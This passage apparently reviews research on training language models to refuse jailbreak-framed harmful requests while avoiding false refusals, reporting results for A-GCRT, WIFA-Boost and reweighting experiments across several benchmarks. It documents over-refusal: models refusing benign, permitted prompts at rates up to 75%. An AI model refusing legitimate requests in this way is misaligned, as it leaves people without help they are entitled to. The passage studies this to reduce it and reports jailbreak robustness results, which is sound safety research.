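Wrapper-based intent-form augmentation (WIFA) puts harmful and benign requests in the same seven kinds of framing. Each group contains the different versions of one request. The 5,750 training examples consist of seven framed versions of each of 250 harmful requests and 500 ordinary instructions, plus two plain versions of each harmful request. For a framed request, the training target restates the underlying request and then gives the original model's response to the plain version, which is a refusal for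 a harmful request and a helpful answer for a benign one.

Wu and colleagues developed two ways to train on these data. WIFA-Boost, which prioritizes safety, trains a model on the full dataset, then again on the harmful examples and the plain benign requests. Anchored group-consistent refusal training (A-GCRT) instead penalizes a model for treating versions of the same request differently.

At each step, A-GCRT draws three framed versions of one request. For each, it computes a score $s$ just after the model has restated the request. This is the model's highest score for a word that typically opens a refusal, minus its highest score for a word that typically opens an answer. A positive value means the model leans towards refusing. With the settings in the main experiments, the loss is

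$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}+0.3\big(\mathrm{Var}(s_1,s_2,s_3)+A\big),\qquad
A=\begin{cases}\max(0,\,5-\bar s) & \text{for a harmful request},\\ \max(0,\,5+\bar s) & \text{for a benign request}.\end{cases}$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for imitating the target responses. The variance term penalizes inconsistent decisions, and the anchor $A$ pushes the mean score $\bar s$ in the correct direction.

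Suppose the three versions of a harmful request score 6, 5 and −2. Their mean is 3, their variance is 12.7 and the anchor is 2, so the two penalties add 4.4 to the loss. If all three versions scored 6, both penalties would be zero. A benign request that scored 3 in every version would also have zero variance, but its anchor would be 8 because the model consistently favours the wrong response.

Experiments on Qwen2.5-7B confirmed that both the variance penalty and the anchor are necessary. The false refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard was 74.5% with only the penalty, 48.7% with only the anchor and 17.4% with both. The next table shows the main results for three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The harmful requests come from five versions of SORRY-Bench that change how requests are presented.

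| Model | Training | Refusals of altered harmful requests | False refusals, OR-Bench-Hard | False refusals, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | None | 22.1% | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Qwen | WIFA-Boost | 63.7% | 56.0% | 20.9% |
| Qwen | A-GCRT | 46.7% | 17.4% | 16.3% |
| Llama | None | 30.5% | 30.9% | 14.4% |
| Llama | WIFA-Boost | 46.8% | 64.3% | 16.7% |
| Llama | A-GCRT | 42.2% | 38.9% | 12.9% |
| Mistral | None | 25.2% | 16.1% | 13.3% |
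| Mistral | WIFA-Boost | 44.1% | 36.9% | 24.1% |
| Mistral | A-GCRT | 41.4% | 28.5% | 11.4% |

A-GCRT increased refusals of the altered harmful requests on every model, but its effect on false refusals differed between tests. On Qwen, false refusals fell on OR-Bench-Hard and rose on XSTest. On Llama and Mistral, they rose on OR-Bench-Hard and fell slightly on XSTest. Wu and colleagues repeated the training with a second source of harmful requests, and none of the six combinations of model and source lowered false refusals on both tests. A single average for the benign-sensitive group would hide these opposite changes.

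The size of Qwen's gain in safety also depends on the judge. According to the main judge, Qwen2.5-72B, safety rose from 22.1% to 46.7%, and about 70% of that rise came from one altered set, in which the requests are encoded. Refusals on that set rose from 10.2% to 97.3%. According to GPT-4o, the original model already refused 97.7% of the encoded requests, and the overall rise was from 48.2% to 59.4%. On the unaltered requests, refusals fell from 66.4% to 63.4% according to the main judge and hardly changed according to GPT-4o. False refusals on OR-Bench-Hard fell according to both judges.

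Tests against unfamiliar attacks give stronger evidence that the safety gains carry over. Across 15 kinds of attack absent from training, the attacks' average success rate on the three models fell from 47.2% to 12.4% with A-GCRT and 9.7% with WIFA-Boost. Two methods that adapt the attack to each model succeeded about 22% and 21% of the time against A-GCRT, compared with almost half the time against the original models.

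The reduction in Qwen's false refusals depended on the anchor's target. When the target was changed from 5 to 2.5, 7.5 or 10, false refusals on OR-Bench-Hard were 29.3%, 49.4% and 61.3%, all above the original model's 25.7%. Wu and colleagues had fixed the target at 5 before trying the other values, so they didn't pick it from these results. But they used one random seed for the final runs, so the variation between runs is unknown.

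Wu and colleagues also trained Qwen on WIFA data without the A-GCRT penalties, varying the number of benign examples from a quarter to twice the number of harmful ones. False refusals on OR-Bench-Hard ranged from 49.1% to 75.0% with no steady trend, and none of these proportions brought them down to the original level. The benign examples were ordinary instructions, however, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of giving extra weight to benign-sensitive prompts. Wu and colleagues mention group DRO as related work but don't compare it with their methods.

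### The missing direct test

No published study appears to have trained a language model with a worst-group preference loss on ordinary, sensitive but benign, and clearly harmful prompts. Each of the closest studies lacks an essential part of this setup.

Some methods, such as SARA (*Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) and Beacon, distinguish harmful from benign prompts but change the reward instead of adapting group weights. On harmful prompts, SARA gives more reward when the model recognizes the danger earlier in its reasoning. On benign prompts, it bases the reward on a judge's rating of how much the answer over-refuses.

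Other methods use a preference loss but don't protect the worst prompt group. In *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) adjust how strongly training acts on the preferred and rejected answers within each pair. The general loss that Horwitz and colleagues describe could give more weight to prompts with bad results, but they focus on differences between opposing answers. They note that weighting prompts this way changes how training proceeds but not the ideal response to any prompt. This agrees with Ramesh and colleagues' result that an ideal model for average training is also ideal for the worst group.

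Chen, Hao and colleagues come closest with an experiment that varies one group's weight and tests the effect on all three kinds of prompt. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on target answers and reduced the weight on harmful examples, leaving the other two weights unchanged. The last column combines four sets of harmful prompts.

| Weight on harmful examples | Answered, XSTest | Answered, OR-Bench-Hard | Answered, OKTest | Safety score, JailbreakBench | Safety score, four other sets |
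|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 89.8% | 66.0% | 92.3% | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 0.75 | 90.2% | 67.6% | 96.0% | 0.91 | 0.94 |
| 0.50 | 89.8% | 68.6% | 96.7% | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Halving the weight did not improve the XSTest score, but it raised scores on the other two harmless-prompt tests by two to four points. Both safety scores fell by about 0.10. GOAL's gradient projection, used without its other component, reached 72.0% on OR-Bench-Hard and kept the JailbreakBench score at 0.95.

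Safety could also fall under GR-DPO, because it too can reduce the harmful group's weight. But this experiment used fixed weights, while GR-DPO would raise the harmful group's weight again if that group's loss became the highest, so safety might not fall this far. GR-DPO would not make that correction if wrong labels or disagreement kept the benign-sensitive group's loss higher.
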